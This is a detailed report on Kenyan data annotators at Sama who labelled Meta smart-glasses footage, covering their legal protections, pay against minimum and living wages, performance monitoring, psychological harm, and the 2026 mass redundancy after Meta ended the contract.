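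The search suggests that the nervous man in the Nairobi hotel had good reason to worry about his employer finding out. It can't confirm the original warning about asking questions, because the search came later and concerned people who had gone outside the company.

### What Kenyan law protects

Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers' Association, told Arends that big technology companies follow labour law where countries take it seriously, but that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow". This is an exaggeration, at least for dismissal, on which Kenya has fairly detailed rules. An annotator whom Sama dismissed for asking a question would probably have had a good case.

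The main statute, the Employment Act of 2007, allows an employer to dismiss a worker only for a valid and fair reason connected with the worker's conduct, capacity or compatibility or with the needs of the business. The employer must also follow a fair procedure, and has to prove the reason if the case goes to court. Before dismissing someone for misconduct or poor performance, the employer must explain the reason in a language the worker understands and listen to the reply, and the worker may bring a colleague or a union representative. A dismissal can be unfair because of the procedure alone.

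Section 46 of the Act lists reasons that an employer may not rely on. One is that the worker has started, or proposes to start, a complaint or other legal proceedings against the employer, unless the complaint is irresponsible and without foundation. A written grievance about sexual footage would have a reasonable claim to this protection. A remark to a team leader is a harder case, because the wording seems meant for formal complaints. But the employer would still need some other valid reason, and a worker's asking where a clip came from is not a valid reason.

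The Occupational Safety and Health Act, also from 2007, bars employers from dismissing or disadvantaging a worker only for complaining about something the worker considers unsafe or a risk to health. The worker doesn't first have to prove that the risk was real. This rule would more clearly cover an annotator who told a supervisor that the clips were causing sleeplessness than one who objected on behalf of the people filmed, since that objection is about someone else's privacy.

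The same Act protects workers who leave a workplace because they reasonably believe it presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health. Legislators were presumably thinking of hazards such as unguarded machines and gas leaks. One clip of consenting adults would be unlikely to meet that standard. Prolonged exposure to violent material might, if a doctor had linked it to the worker's symptoms, but that situation fits Sama's earlier moderation work better than the glasses project.

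Kenyan law gives the least protection to workers who go to the press. As of 2025, the country had no general law protecting whistleblowers, although legislators had put forward several bills. The Bribery Act of 2016 protects people who report bribery, so it wouldn't help an annotator who reported bedroom footage. The Access to Information Act of the same year is more useful because it bars employers from penalising a person who discloses information obtained in confidence at work, if the disclosure is in the public interest. Disclosure to a law enforcement agency or an appropriate public body automatically meets that test. An annotator who spoke to a reporter would have had to persuade a court that the public interest outweighed the promise of secrecy, so going to the ODPC, Kenya's privacy regulator, would have been considerably safer.

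The Employment Act sets minimum terms and voids any agreement to give them up, so a confidentiality agreement can't remove the Act's protections. Few annotators are likely to have known this, and an unenforceable agreement can still keep people quiet if they think a court would enforce it.

### If an annotator declined a sex clip

Suppose an annotator opens a clip of a couple having sex and tells her team leader she won't label it, and Sama dismisses her the same afternoon.

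If Sama dismissed an annotator for refusing to label a clip, its best argument would be that she disobeyed an order. The Employment Act allows dismissal without notice when a worker knowingly refuses a lawful and proper command within her duties. The company could say that she took a job labelling whatever the client sent, including that clip, and that a business can't run if each employee chooses which clips to label.

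She could reply that the order was not lawful and proper. The couple may never have agreed to let a stranger watch them, so Meta and Sama may have had no right under data protection law to give her the clip. She could add that, according to the former Meta employees, sensitive data wasn't supposed to go into training, so her refusal would have matched Meta's own rule. This seems a decent argument, but there doesn't appear to be a Kenyan ruling on whether an annotator may refuse a clip for such a reason, and it isn't clear how a judge would decide. Much would depend on her contract, and her position would be weaker if Sama had warned her about sexual material when it hired her.

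Grace would find it much easier to challenge the procedure. Sama would have owed her an explanation and a hearing even if it called the refusal gross misconduct, and dismissing her within hours makes a proper hearing unlikely. A court could award her up to twelve months' gross pay, which on her salary is 360,000 shillings (about $2,760), though judges often award less. That would be a lot of money for her but a small sum for a company with a large Meta contract, and it might take years to arrive.

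An annotator who labels a clip as instructed and afterwards asks her team leader why it was in the queue has not disobeyed any instruction, and Sama would struggle to name a valid reason for dismissing her. The worker in the Swedish investigation described something much closer to this than to an outright refusal. If people really were "gone" for asking questions, Sama was fairly clearly breaking the law.

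In practice she might still lose. She would have to show that Sama had dismissed her unfairly before the company had to justify its reason, and the phone ban would have left her with little evidence of the conversation. If she was on a fixed-term contract, Sama could have waited for it to end. Kenyan courts don't normally treat a decision not to renew as a dismissal, unless the employer gave the worker good grounds to expect a renewal. A manager could get rid of an awkward worker this way without giving a reason, and her colleagues would know only that she had asked a question and no longer worked there.

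### What Sama and Meta replied

Neither company appears to have answered this charge in public. Sama didn't respond to the Swedish newspapers' questions before publication. It later said it was not aware of workflows with sexual content, but did not say what happened to workers who objected to the clips.

That statement is also not evidence that workers felt free to complain. If they were right that they could lose their jobs for asking questions, few would have asked, and managers could truthfully say they knew of no problem. Sama would have been equally unaware if there had been hardly any intimate clips to complain about.

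In April Sama told the BBC that it had consistently met its clients' operational, security and quality standards and that nobody had notified it of a failure, according to Futurism's *X-Rated Specs*. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards and that it took the workers' claims seriously. Meta didn't specify which standards it meant, though they could include treating workers well. Neither company mentioned refusing clips or asking questions in these statements.

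Meta's firmest denial came in September, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them". The spokesperson was responding to American consumers who accuse the company of misleading buyers about privacy, so the statement does not deny what annotators said about their workplace. Arends asked both companies for comment on the search for leakers and had received no reply when the article came out in June.

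Meta and Sama could have responded to the workers' claim that they could not refuse or complain fairly easily, without revealing anything about the people in the footage. Meta could have said whether its software let annotators skip or flag a clip, and how many times they did. Sama could have published how many people left the glasses project before April and the reasons it recorded for each departure, without naming them.

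## Pay, shifts, monitoring and psychological support

### One night at work

In April 2026 Grace, the former employee who described the search for leakers, was on the night shift. She told Arends that she got to the office at 10 p.m., checked in with a biometric scan, switched on Zoho, the software Sama used to monitor attendance, and logged off at 6 a.m. Meta's own tracking system ran alongside Zoho and recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily output.

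That makes an eight-hour shift, whereas workers in the February investigation described ten-hour shifts. Both accounts could be right, since Sama may have run different shifts for different teams, or the longer figure may include overtime. Whether ten-hour shifts broke Kenyan rules depends partly on how many a person worked in a week. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage*, a page of official pay rates for Kenya's cities, puts a normal week at usually 45 hours and the general limit at 52. Four ten-hour shifts fit within a normal week. Five come to 50 hours, which is within the limit, but Sama would normally have owed overtime pay for the last five hours.

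Some compulsory work may have gone unpaid. Fairwork (2025), a research project in Oxford and Berlin that scores employers on working conditions, interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda. They said that meeting targets, correcting rejected work and attending meetings or wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Some felt pressured to work unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal. Sama responded by rewriting its overtime policy to count these activities as working time, and told workers and managers about the change. Grace should have benefited from the new policy by April 2026, but managers may not have followed it on busy nights.

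The interviews are better evidence that these problems existed than of how common they were. Sama agreed to take part in the study but did not let the researchers visit its offices or survey the whole workforce. Fairwork therefore recruited people through unions, worker organisations and social media, which probably overrepresented dissatisfied workers. Fairwork also did not say which clients the interviewees worked for, so they may not have included anyone from the glasses project.

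### What Grace earned

Grace earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230. If she worked 22 eight-hour shifts a month (176 hours), roughly a five-day week, and Sama counted every hour as paid, she earned about 170 shillings, or $1.31, an hour. Someone who worked 22 ten-hour shifts for the same pay would have earned about 136 shillings, or $1.05, an hour.

After income tax and compulsory pension, health insurance and housing contributions, Grace probably took home around 26,000 shillings. "It wasn't really enough but it was something," she told Arends.

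Grace's pay was close to the lowest Sama offered. Fairwork reports that in August 2025 the company raised its minimum monthly salary in Kenya from 30,120 shillings to 30,805. She was presumably rounding one of these figures. If so, she was earning almost nothing above the minimum after ten years of experience, which fits her complaint that she was "still stagnant".

Relative to the minimum wage, Grace also earned less than the average in the randomised trial of Sama's job referrals. Vota reports that the full paper put pay at the delivery centre at about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. In April 2026 Grace earned about 1.9 times the basic minimum for a general worker in Nairobi. The comparison is loose, because the $301 may include the value of the benefits and Grace is only one person. But average tenure in the trial was 25 months in 2020, so one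 would expect somebody with Grace's experience to earn more than the average. Either Sama paid little extra for experience or its wages had not kept pace with the legal minimum, and quite possibly both.

Clients paid far more for an hour of work than the workers received. In the American television report that Rev transcribed, a civil rights activist put typical pay at $1.50 to $2 an hour and a former worker put it at $2 before tax, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker. Sama also had to cover supervisors, offices, computers and counsellors from the difference. Meta's rate for the glasses work isn't public. At OpenAI's rate, Grace's 176 hours a month would have brought Sama $2,200, and she would have received about a tenth of that.

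### Against the minimum wage

Kenya sets different minimum wages for different occupations, and employers generally owe a housing allowance on top. Khusoko (2026) puts the allowance at 15 per cent in an article on domestic workers. The minimum wages rose soon after Grace received her redundancy notice. The new rates, set out in the Kenya Gazette's *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* (2026), apply from 1 May. The table adds the allowance to the basic monthly wage for both the old and new rates.

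| Occupation in Nairobi | Minimum in April 2026, with allowance | Minimum from 1 May 2026, with allowance |
|---|---|---|
| General worker | 18,531 shillings | 20,755 shillings |
| Junior clerk | 23,976 shillings | 26,853 shillings |
| Clerk | 28,541 shillings | 31,966 shillings |

In April, when Grace was working the night shift, 30,000 shillings was above all three minimums. Fairwork also confirmed that Sama paid its workers more than the legal minimum, reliably and on time.

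Whether the pay meets the minimum wage under the new rates depends on how annotation is classified. Neither set of rates lists data annotators. If a court treated them as general workers, a salary of 30,000 shillings would be 45% above the current minimum. If it treated them as clerks, the same salary would be about 2,000 shillings too low, unless Sama also paid a housing allowance. Even Sama's higher salary floor of 30,805 shillings would fall short. Drawing precise boxes and checking transcripts seems closer to clerical work than to general work such as sweeping floors, but there doesn't appear to be a Kenyan ruling on the question.

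Grace had a monthly salary, so the relevant minimum wage in the order is the monthly one. For a general labourer in Nairobi, it comes to about 103 shillings an hour over 176 hours, before the housing allowance, compared with Grace's 170. The minimum for labourers hired by the hour is much higher, now 161.34 shillings, but it doesn't apply to employees on monthly contracts.

### Whether Sama paid a living wage

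A living wage is meant to cover a decent life for a worker's family, and it is usually well above the legal minimum. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025) estimates it at 40,655 shillings a month for the towns around that lake, northwest of Nairobi. The estimate uses the Anker method, which starts from the cost of a basic but decent life for a family of five, 56,762 shillings a month. Such a family has 1.69 workers on average, so each must take home about 33,600 shillings. The rest of the 40,655 shillings covers tax and other deductions.

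Grace's salary was 74% of that estimate. The gap was probably wider in Nairobi, because rents there are generally higher than in a lakeside town.

Sama claimed otherwise on the day it announced the redundancies. *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (Kimani, 2026) quotes a statement by Annepeace Alwala, the company's country lead: "Our teams receive living wages and full benefits." Alwala and Grace can both be right, because Sama was using an unusual definition of a living wage. The company told Fairwork that it followed the Anker method, but Fairwork found that Sama left a worker's dependants out of the cost of food, which is typically a poor household's largest expense.

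A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If food makes up 40% of the Naivasha family's costs and all five people eat equally, the food bill is about 22,700 shillings and the 1.69 workers' share of it is about 7,700. Counting only the workers' food lowers the family's costs to about 41,700 shillings. Each worker then needs to take home about 24,700, which means a salary of roughly 28,000 before deductions. Sama's minimum of 30,805 and Grace's 30,000 are both above that. The 40% is an assumption, and Sama's calculation isn't public, but the omission Fairwork identified is large enough to explain the disagreement.

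In 2023, Fairwork gave Sama credit for committing to a living wage. It withheld that credit in 2025 because the new salaries were still below independent estimates that count dependants. Workers told Fairwork's researchers that they lived hand to mouth and sometimes relied on loans. Sama's statement that it pays living wages seems to have been true only in a sense it didn't explain, since most people would take it to mean that staff can feed their children.

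Alwala may also have been describing typical pay, with Grace near the bottom of the scale. An anonymised payroll for the 1,108 people would settle this if it gave each person's gross pay, allowances, paid hours and length of service. As a description of typical pay, Alwala's claim would be roughly right if most of them earned more than 40,000 shillings, which would make Grace an exception, and wrong if most earned close to 30,805.

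The payroll would also need to include the months without pay. Sama workers on fixed-term contracts told Fairwork about being "benched", which meant waiting without wages or benefits for a possible new contract. Somebody who earned 30,000 shillings a month but was benched for two months of the year would average 25,000 a month over the year.

The claim about benefits is better supported. Fairwork saw evidence that fixed-term staff had private health insurance and annual, sick, maternity and paternity leave, though people on casual contracts did not get all of these. Medical cover is worth a good deal to a family in Nairobi, so salaries alone somewhat understate what Sama provided.

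Meta gave Kimani its standard reply about contractor pay, that it requires partners to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support. This could be true even if Grace's salary was too low to live on, because the rest of the industry pays badly. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers that it ran with the Data Labelers Association. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main employer or platform, and men 26,107. The sample is small and includes people who work through online platforms, and the averages don't account for hours worked. Even so, Grace's salary seems to have been fairly good for Kenyan data work.

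### How scores govern the work

Companies that run annotation projects commonly score workers on speed and accuracy. The speed score is usually the number of tasks a worker finishes in an hour or a shift, which a supervisor compares with a target. To measure accuracy, a checker reviews some of the worker's labels, or the software mixes in tasks with known answers.

Two careful people rarely draw exactly the same box, so a box can't simply be marked right or wrong. A common score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, an annotator draws a box around a bed, 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the checker draws one the same size but 10 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 90 × 50 = 4,500 square pixels and together cover 5,500, so the score is 0.82. A project that requires 0.9 would reject the annotator's box, even though both people found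 the bed. It isn't known which measure or pass mark Meta used for the glasses footage.

An annotator who rushes to meet a target makes more mistakes, and the time spent correcting them may not count towards the next target. Working slowly and carefully protects the accuracy score but risks missing the target. The easiest way to meet both demands is to skip breaks or stay late. Workers who told Fairwork about unpaid overtime listed meeting targets and correcting rejected work among its causes.

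One Sama worker, whom Fairwork calls David, had been there since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts, which the company renewed according to his performance scores. As of October 2025, Sama gave no one in these jobs a permanent contract, even after several years of service, so people could lose their jobs after a run of bad scores without being formally dismissed. Another worker said that missing targets could lead to a formal warning, and repeated failures to a meeting with the personnel department. David also said that managers controlled even toilet visits and that "you feel like you are always being watched".

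Sama told Fairwork that it had begun to set daily targets automatically from each team's average performance, so that people could meet them within normal hours. This is probably better than letting a manager pick a number, but a target set at the average can keep rising. If five annotators finish 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 clips in a shift, the average is 50. If that becomes the target, the two slowest have to speed up, perhaps by cutting their breaks. Once they reach 50, the average rises to 53, and three people are now below it. Sama could avoid this by setting the target somewhat below the average or by changing it only rarely. Fairwork reports that changes to targets are supposed to be based on performance evidence, but doesn't give the formula.

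It is also unclear how many of Sama's reforms applied to the glasses project. In 2023 the company stopped using software that monitored workers' screens. It also promised not to blame workers for errors caused by SamaHub, its own annotation platform. But Grace said her project ran on Meta's software, and that Meta's system recorded her breaks and output. Sama could therefore keep to both reforms while Meta tracked the annotators in detail. Grace's account doesn't establish what Meta did with these records, or whether Sama's managers could see them and use them to decide whose contract to renew.

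Other data workers in Kenya describe similar pressures. Joan Kinyua, who labelled data before becoming president of the Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that workers can sit at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task will arrive, and still have targets to meet. She was describing work across several online platforms, whereas Grace had a salary that didn't depend on the number of clips in the queue.

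AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) gives the fullest list of what outsourcing companies measure, including tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed, idle time and attendance. Workers said the results affected their shifts, bonuses, discipline and contract renewals. Most of the people quoted were moderators. One, from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to review ambiguous posts about the war there and said this hurt reviewers' bonuses because the system still required quick decisions. Annotators judging unclear requests to Meta's assistant could have had the same difficulty, but there is no testimony about it from the glasses project.

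### Harm to annotators

There appears to be no published medical study of the people who labelled the glasses footage. The evidence on harm comes from other annotation projects and, to a much greater extent, from content moderation.

The closest comparison is probably the experience of Michael Geoffrey Asia, the former Sama worker with a loan for a child's cancer treatment. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Asia spent eight hours a day at another company labelling pornography frame by frame. After months of this, Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and had trouble having sex.

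This shows that sexual material can harm an annotator even when it contains no violence. But Asia had much heavier exposure than the glasses annotators, whose queues also contained living rooms and street signs. Asia also had a second job after each shift, exchanging sexual messages with strangers under invented identities, and it's impossible to say how much of the damage came from which job. On the other hand, some of the people in the glasses footage didn't know that others would watch, as people in commercial pornography mostly do, and several annotators were plainly uncomfortable about that.

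Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, told AFP about spending whole days on images of dead bodies and crime scenes, with no mental health support. Labellers had to zoom in on wounds and outline them. An annotator has to keep looking at an image until the outline is right, whereas a content moderator can often make a decision after a few seconds. Annotation can therefore be harsher than moderation when the material is equally bad.

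Ordinary annotation is tiring too. Six in ten of the workers in WageIndicator's survey found their work mentally exhausting. They answered voluntarily while Kenyan data workers were losing their jobs, and nine in ten were worried about the future, so the figure probably reflects insecurity as well as the work. A Sama image annotator told Fairwork that the work was mentally draining and left her brain feeling shut in "a tiny container". In 2023, Fairwork also found that Sama's workers were at risk of burnout and of secondary traumatic stress, which is trauma symptoms in people exposed to the suffering of others. Sama had left content moderation by then, but some of those workers may have done it earlier.

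Moderators of violent posts describe more severe effects. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a former university science teacher who moderated Facebook posts at Sama and saw his friends' faces in the material within a few weeks. James Oyange, who moderated social media for an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work*, that the videos made him wonder whether passers-by could do what he had seen people do on screen. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reported in November that moderators were still pressing Meta over damage to their mental health and that some had submitted medical diagnoses in their lawsuit.

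These accounts are strong evidence that Sama's moderation work was dangerous, but they can't be applied to the glasses project, where there are no reports of annotators watching killings. A reasonable guess is that the footage distressed some annotators and seriously harmed few, and that those most at risk were the ones who often saw sexual clips or had to read disturbing conversations. Better evidence on how often such material came up could change that guess in either direction.

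Working a night shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. disrupts sleep regardless of what is on the screen, and lack of sleep makes people anxious and low. If many of Grace's colleagues had insomnia, that alone wouldn't show that the footage had caused it. A useful study would compare glasses annotators with people who labelled harmless material on the same shifts at the same pay. This would have been easy to arrange until April, because Sama had both groups.

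### The counsellors

Sama and Grace agree that counsellors were available at the office. In April Alwala called them "qualified and licensed practitioners" and said staff had consistently had access to on-site counselling, full medical benefits and other wellness resources. Sama had made similar claims for years. When the company still moderated Facebook posts, Shriram Natarajan, the head of its Nairobi office, said in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that Sama invested heavily in wellness programmes and competitive salaries because the job was tough.

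Grace's complaint that the counsellors had lunch with top management is consistent with Alwala's account, because a licensed counsellor can be friendly with managers. But annotators also had reason to worry that admitting they weren't coping could affect their next contract. Workers told Fairwork they feared that even raising a grievance could hurt their chances of renewal. In 2025 Sama promised to keep grievance history out of renewal decisions, but Fairwork couldn't yet judge whether the promise worked, and it isn't clear that it covered what people told a counsellor.

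Grace also complained that wellness was "the only thing that they offered us" when the job ended. Counselling may help somebody distressed about losing a job, but it doesn't replace their lost income.

Shift times may also have made counselling harder to get. The counsellors had lunch with managers, so they presumably worked during the day, while Grace's April shift ended at 6 a.m. If no counsellor was on duty at night, she would have had to wait after her shift or come back in her own time. If one was, Meta's system might have recorded a session during her shift as a long break. Fairwork found that even compulsory wellness sessions could go unpaid until Sama changed its policy.

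Sama revised its policy on workplace illness and injury to include mental health conditions caused by the work, which may matter more than the counselling. An annotator with a diagnosis could then ask the company to treat it as it would a physical injury. But the change helps only people who can show that the work made them ill, and the annotators had no copies of the clips they had seen. Meta's software presumably recorded which clips it sent to whom, so Meta probably held the best evidence for such a claim.

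## How the Meta contract ended and 1,108 workers lost their jobs

The work for Meta stopped well before the workers lost their jobs. Grace told Arends that around midnight on the day the Swedish newspapers published, Meta cleared all the queues and "nothing was coming to our end". She is the only source for the hour, but it is plausible. Midnight in Nairobi was one in the afternoon at Meta's headquarters in California, so staff there could have read about the investigation that morning and acted on it.

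Meta told the BBC in April that it had paused its work with Sama "last month", meaning March, while it looked into the workers' claims (the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report). Grace says the work stopped on the night of 27 February. Perhaps Meta emptied the queues at once and made the pause official a few days later.

Grace's April night shifts are harder to explain. She was still clocking in that month, with Meta's tracking system running, although the queues had supposedly been empty since February. Meta may have stopped only some projects, or sent some work back after a while. Sama may also have kept people on shift with no work for weeks while it waited for Meta to decide.

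Associated Press (2026) reported that Meta then sent Sama a formal notice ending what Sama called a "major engagement" at its Nairobi office. The date of that notice isn't public. Kamau's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026) reported that Sama tried and failed to persuade Meta to reconsider. On 16 April, Sama issued a "formal notice of intended redundancy" to 1,108 people. Kamau expected the layoffs to take effect at the end of April. Radio Generation's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Nairobi workers after Meta ends contract* (2026) put them slightly earlier, before the contract formally ended later that month.

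### How many of them worked on the glasses

Neither company has published how many of the 1,108 workers were on the terminated workstream. TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* quotes Sama's statement that "a significant number" were. Capital FM and TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported this as "most". They may be right, but a company could also call 400 of them a significant number.

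TechCabal describes the workstream as annotation for Meta's AI systems, including the glasses, so only some of its workers labelled glasses footage. Many of the 1,108 who lost their jobs had probably never seen a clip filmed in someone's bedroom.

Some reports, including Kamau's and *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (Nzomo, 2026), describe the lost contract as content moderation. The Associated Press points out that Sama had already stopped moderating for Meta. Kamau also mentions reports that the outsourcing firm Majorel will replace Sama, but this may be a confusion with 2023, when Majorel took over Facebook moderation in Nairobi.

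Sama hasn't explained why it also laid off people outside the terminated workstream. Some may have been supervisors, trainers or office staff whose jobs depended on the number of annotators. Others may have labelled data for a different client and lost their jobs to more senior colleagues from the Meta project. The distinction matters legally because an employer has to justify each redundancy.

### What Kenyan law requires

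Section 40 of the Employment Act sets the conditions for redundancy, which Kenyan law treats as the loss of a job through no fault of the employee because the work is no longer needed. Kenya Law's *Cargill Kenya Limited v Mwaka & 3 others* (2021) carries the full text of the section along with the Court of Appeal's reading of it. Roughly, an employer has to take these steps:

1. Give written notice to each affected employee, or to the union if the employee belongs to one, and to the local labour officer. The notice has to give the reasons for the redundancy and its extent, at least a month before the jobs end. The Act states the month only for union members, but the Court of Appeal saw no rational reason to give anyone else less.
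2. Consult the workers or their union about ways to avoid the job losses or soften them, such as finding people other work. The Act doesn't mention consultation. The judges inferred it from the purpose of the notice, the constitution and international labour standards.
3. Choose who goes, with regard to seniority, skill, ability and reliability. The employer doesn't always have to start with the newest staff, but it has to show that it applied its criteria fairly.
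4. Pay each person for untaken leave, a month's notice or a month's wages in its place, and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service.

An employer can meet most of the legal requirements for redundancy and still lose in court. Cargill gave its staff about a month's notice and paid severance of 23 days' pay per year of service, well above the minimum. It also hired consultants to evaluate every position. But it couldn't show that it had consulted anybody or produce the scores it had used to choose whom to dismiss. The Court of Appeal found the redundancies unfair and awarded the four employees four months' gross pay each, less than the six to eight months the trial judge had awarded.

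In April, Sama said it was cutting the jobs because it had lost the Meta contract, and that it was following Section 40. That section doesn't apply when an employer ends jobs because of insolvency, but Perrigo didn't report the company's liquidation until November.

### Six days' notice

The Oversight Lab, a campaign group advising the dismissed workers, said Sama issued the notice on 16 April and reportedly told people to leave the premises by the 22nd. "A redundancy cannot be undertaken within less than five days," it said in a statement quoted by HapaKenya. The dates are six days apart, so the group was presumably counting working days, of which there were four.

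The law required a month's notice, which would have run until 16 May. Sama would have broken the law by ending people's employment on either 22 April, with six days' notice, or 30 April, with 14 days' notice.

But workers can leave the building before their employment ends. In the Cargill case, the company wrote to a human resources assistant on 29 January 2015, put her on paid leave from the next day and ended her employment on 28 February. The Court of Appeal accepted that notice, though it found against Cargill on other grounds. Sama could likewise have sent its annotators home by 22 April and kept them on full pay until 16 May. It would have had a decent reason to do so, since people with no work and a grievance would otherwise have been near confidential material.

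The termination date in a worker's letter and the last payslip would show which of these happened. Reports that the cuts would take effect in April suggest a breach, but the journalists may have assumed that the jobs would end with the Meta contract. Sama said it had made all the required notifications. Equidem, a labour rights group, asked the Kenyan government in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta’s evasion* to investigate both the notice periods and the consultation.

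Sama might also have paid workers an extra month's wages and let them go early, but this probably wouldn't have made up for short notice. Section 40 lists the month's notice and the month's pay as separate conditions. The Court of Appeal also treated the notice as the start of consultation, which would serve no purpose after workers had lost their jobs.

It isn't known whether Sama consulted its staff. The Court of Appeal had in mind talks with workers, unions and labour officials. Sama's talks with Meta were a real attempt to save the jobs and should count for something, but these other groups might have had ideas that Meta had no reason to raise, such as shorter hours for everyone, transfers to other clients, or starting the job cuts with people who already wanted to leave. Consulting 1,108 people within a month is hard, and it is much harder after they have left the workplace.

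Meta paused the work in March at the latest. Having lost so much work, Sama could have issued its notice of intended redundancy then, while still trying to win the client back, and workers would have had their full month of notice. An early notice might have driven away good annotators and made it harder to resume the work if Meta relented. That was a reasonable worry for the company, but waiting shifted the risk to the staff.

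### The Nokia ruling

On 25 June 2026 Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court ordered Nokia's Kenyan subsidiary to pay a former employee, Byron Otega, 9.8 million shillings (about $76,000). TechCabal's *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs, raising startup risks* reports that an employer can no longer simply cite restructuring and must prove that a genuine business change made the job unnecessary.

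Nokia had reorganised the teams that served the phone company Safaricom in Kenya and Ethiopia. It sent Otega a formal notice on 9 May 2023 and ended his employment nearly twelve weeks later, on 31 July. According to Mwanaspoti's *Court sets tougher test for layoffs, tightens redundancy rules*, Nokia said it had also notified the labour officer, consulted staff and paid every statutory benefit. Nokia lost the case because it had recruited account managers in Ethiopia shortly before declaring Otega's job redundant, which suggested the work still existed. The judge also found no meaningful consultation, no fair selection among people in similar roles, and no evidence that Nokia had offered Otega another job.

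The ruling came ten weeks after Sama's notice, but it concerned a redundancy from 2023, so a court could apply the same reasoning to events in April 2026. EY (2026) describes a September 2025 decision in which the same court had already required employers to support a restructuring with evidence and to specify the affected departments or roles in the notice.

Sama would have a stronger case than Nokia that the redundancy was genuine, at least for workers on the terminated workstream. The court listed the closure of a department among the changes that can justify redundancy, and Sama can show that it lost a client. For other workers, it would have to show that their work had disappeared too.

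Sama's choice of whom to dismiss could be harder to defend. For example, if it dismissed an annotator with ten years' service from the Meta project but kept one with a year's service to draw boxes for another client, a judge might ask why the newer one stayed. The judge might regard the two as one class of employees if they did much the same job. Sama could answer that the other client's project needed particular training, but it would need records to prove it. Sama would not have had to choose between workers if it closed the whole workstream and had no comparable jobs elsewhere.

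Otega also claimed that Nokia was retaliating against him for complaints about a manager. The findings Mwanaspoti reports concern the job, the consultation and the selection, and Otega received the maximum twelve months' pay based on them. A former Sama worker could therefore win without proving Meta's motives.

### What a worker with ten years' service was owed

Grace had worked for Sama for over a decade and earned 30,000 shillings a month. Her minimum severance was 15 days' pay for each completed year, or 150 days' pay for ten years. At 1,000 shillings a day, based on a 30-day month, that came to about 150,000 shillings ($1,150). Based on 26 working days a month, it would be about 173,000 shillings.

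If Sama let her go without a month's notice, it also owed her 30,000 shillings in wages. That brings the total to 180,000 shillings before deductions, or six months' pay, plus pay for any untaken leave.

Most of the others were probably due much less. Vota reports an average tenure of 25 months. Someone with that tenure and Grace's salary would get severance for two completed years, or 30,000 shillings.

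Kenyan law requires severance only for redundancy, according to WageIndicator's *Notice and Severance*, so a worker whose fixed-term contract ran out in April might have received nothing. Someone who had worked on consecutive contracts since 2021 had at least four completed years if the service counted as continuous, which is worth 60,000 shillings at Grace's rate. If Sama counted only the latest contract and it had lasted less than a year, the same person would get no severance. Sama could cite the months when workers were "benched" without pay to justify counting only the latest contract, but a court might well reject that argument, especially if the worker had been doing the same job throughout.

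There appears to be no public record of what Sama paid. Taken literally, Grace's remark that counselling was the only thing on offer would mean she received no severance, but she may have meant that Sama offered nothing beyond what the law required.

A worker who proved that the redundancy was unfair could also get compensation. The award in the Cargill case was four months' pay, which would be 120,000 shillings for Grace. If all 1,108 people won the same award on the same salary, the total would be about 133 million shillings, or roughly $1 million. If Sama did cut the notice short, it risked having to pay that sum to save about a fifth as much, which is what it would have cost to keep them all on minimum pay from 22 April until 16 May.

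### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta told the BBC that it ended the work because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that nobody had ever notified it of a failure. Naftali Wambalo, the former Facebook moderator, believed that Meta didn't want workers talking about human review of the footage, and said the standards were "standards of secrecy". Grace said managers told staff that the contract ended because of "the exposé from the Swedish journalists".

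Wambalo had spoken to workers on the glasses contract, but he was giving an opinion about Meta's reasons and is suing the company. Grace was repeating what managers said. The managers or their superiors had presumably dealt with Meta, which makes their explanation more credible than office gossip, but they also had an interest in blaming journalists rather than their own company.

Of the possible explanations, Sama's public statement came closest to ordinary commercial change. Annepeace Alwala, its country lead, said that "client programs evolve". Kamau wrote that Meta had decided not to renew the contract, and allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* reported that Sama couldn't secure an extension. If the contract was about to expire anyway, Meta may have been reviewing it before the Swedish coverage appeared. Meta could also send the work elsewhere,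 as it had bought a large stake in the data-labelling company Scale AI in 2025.

Commercial reasons may have made it easier for Meta to leave, but they are unlikely to explain why it left when it did. Meta gave standards as its reason. Someone cleared the queues at midnight, which is not how a planned change of supplier normally begins. Sales of the glasses were also rising fast, so Meta's need for labelled footage was probably not shrinking.

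Concern about the footage fits the timing better. Whatever other motives it had, Meta was right to stop the clips that night once it learned that annotators had been describing people's private lives to reporters. Meta also faced pressure from regulators. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to the company about the report soon after publication, and Kenya's privacy regulator announced an investigation.

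This explanation has two problems. First, Meta's own systems chose the clips and blurred the faces, so the intimate footage in the queue was mainly Meta's failure, and a new contractor would have received the same clips. Second, the reporters had been asking Meta since December at the latest how it kept sensitive material away from annotators. Nothing suggests that Meta paused the work then, and the main change by the end of February was that the public knew about the problem.

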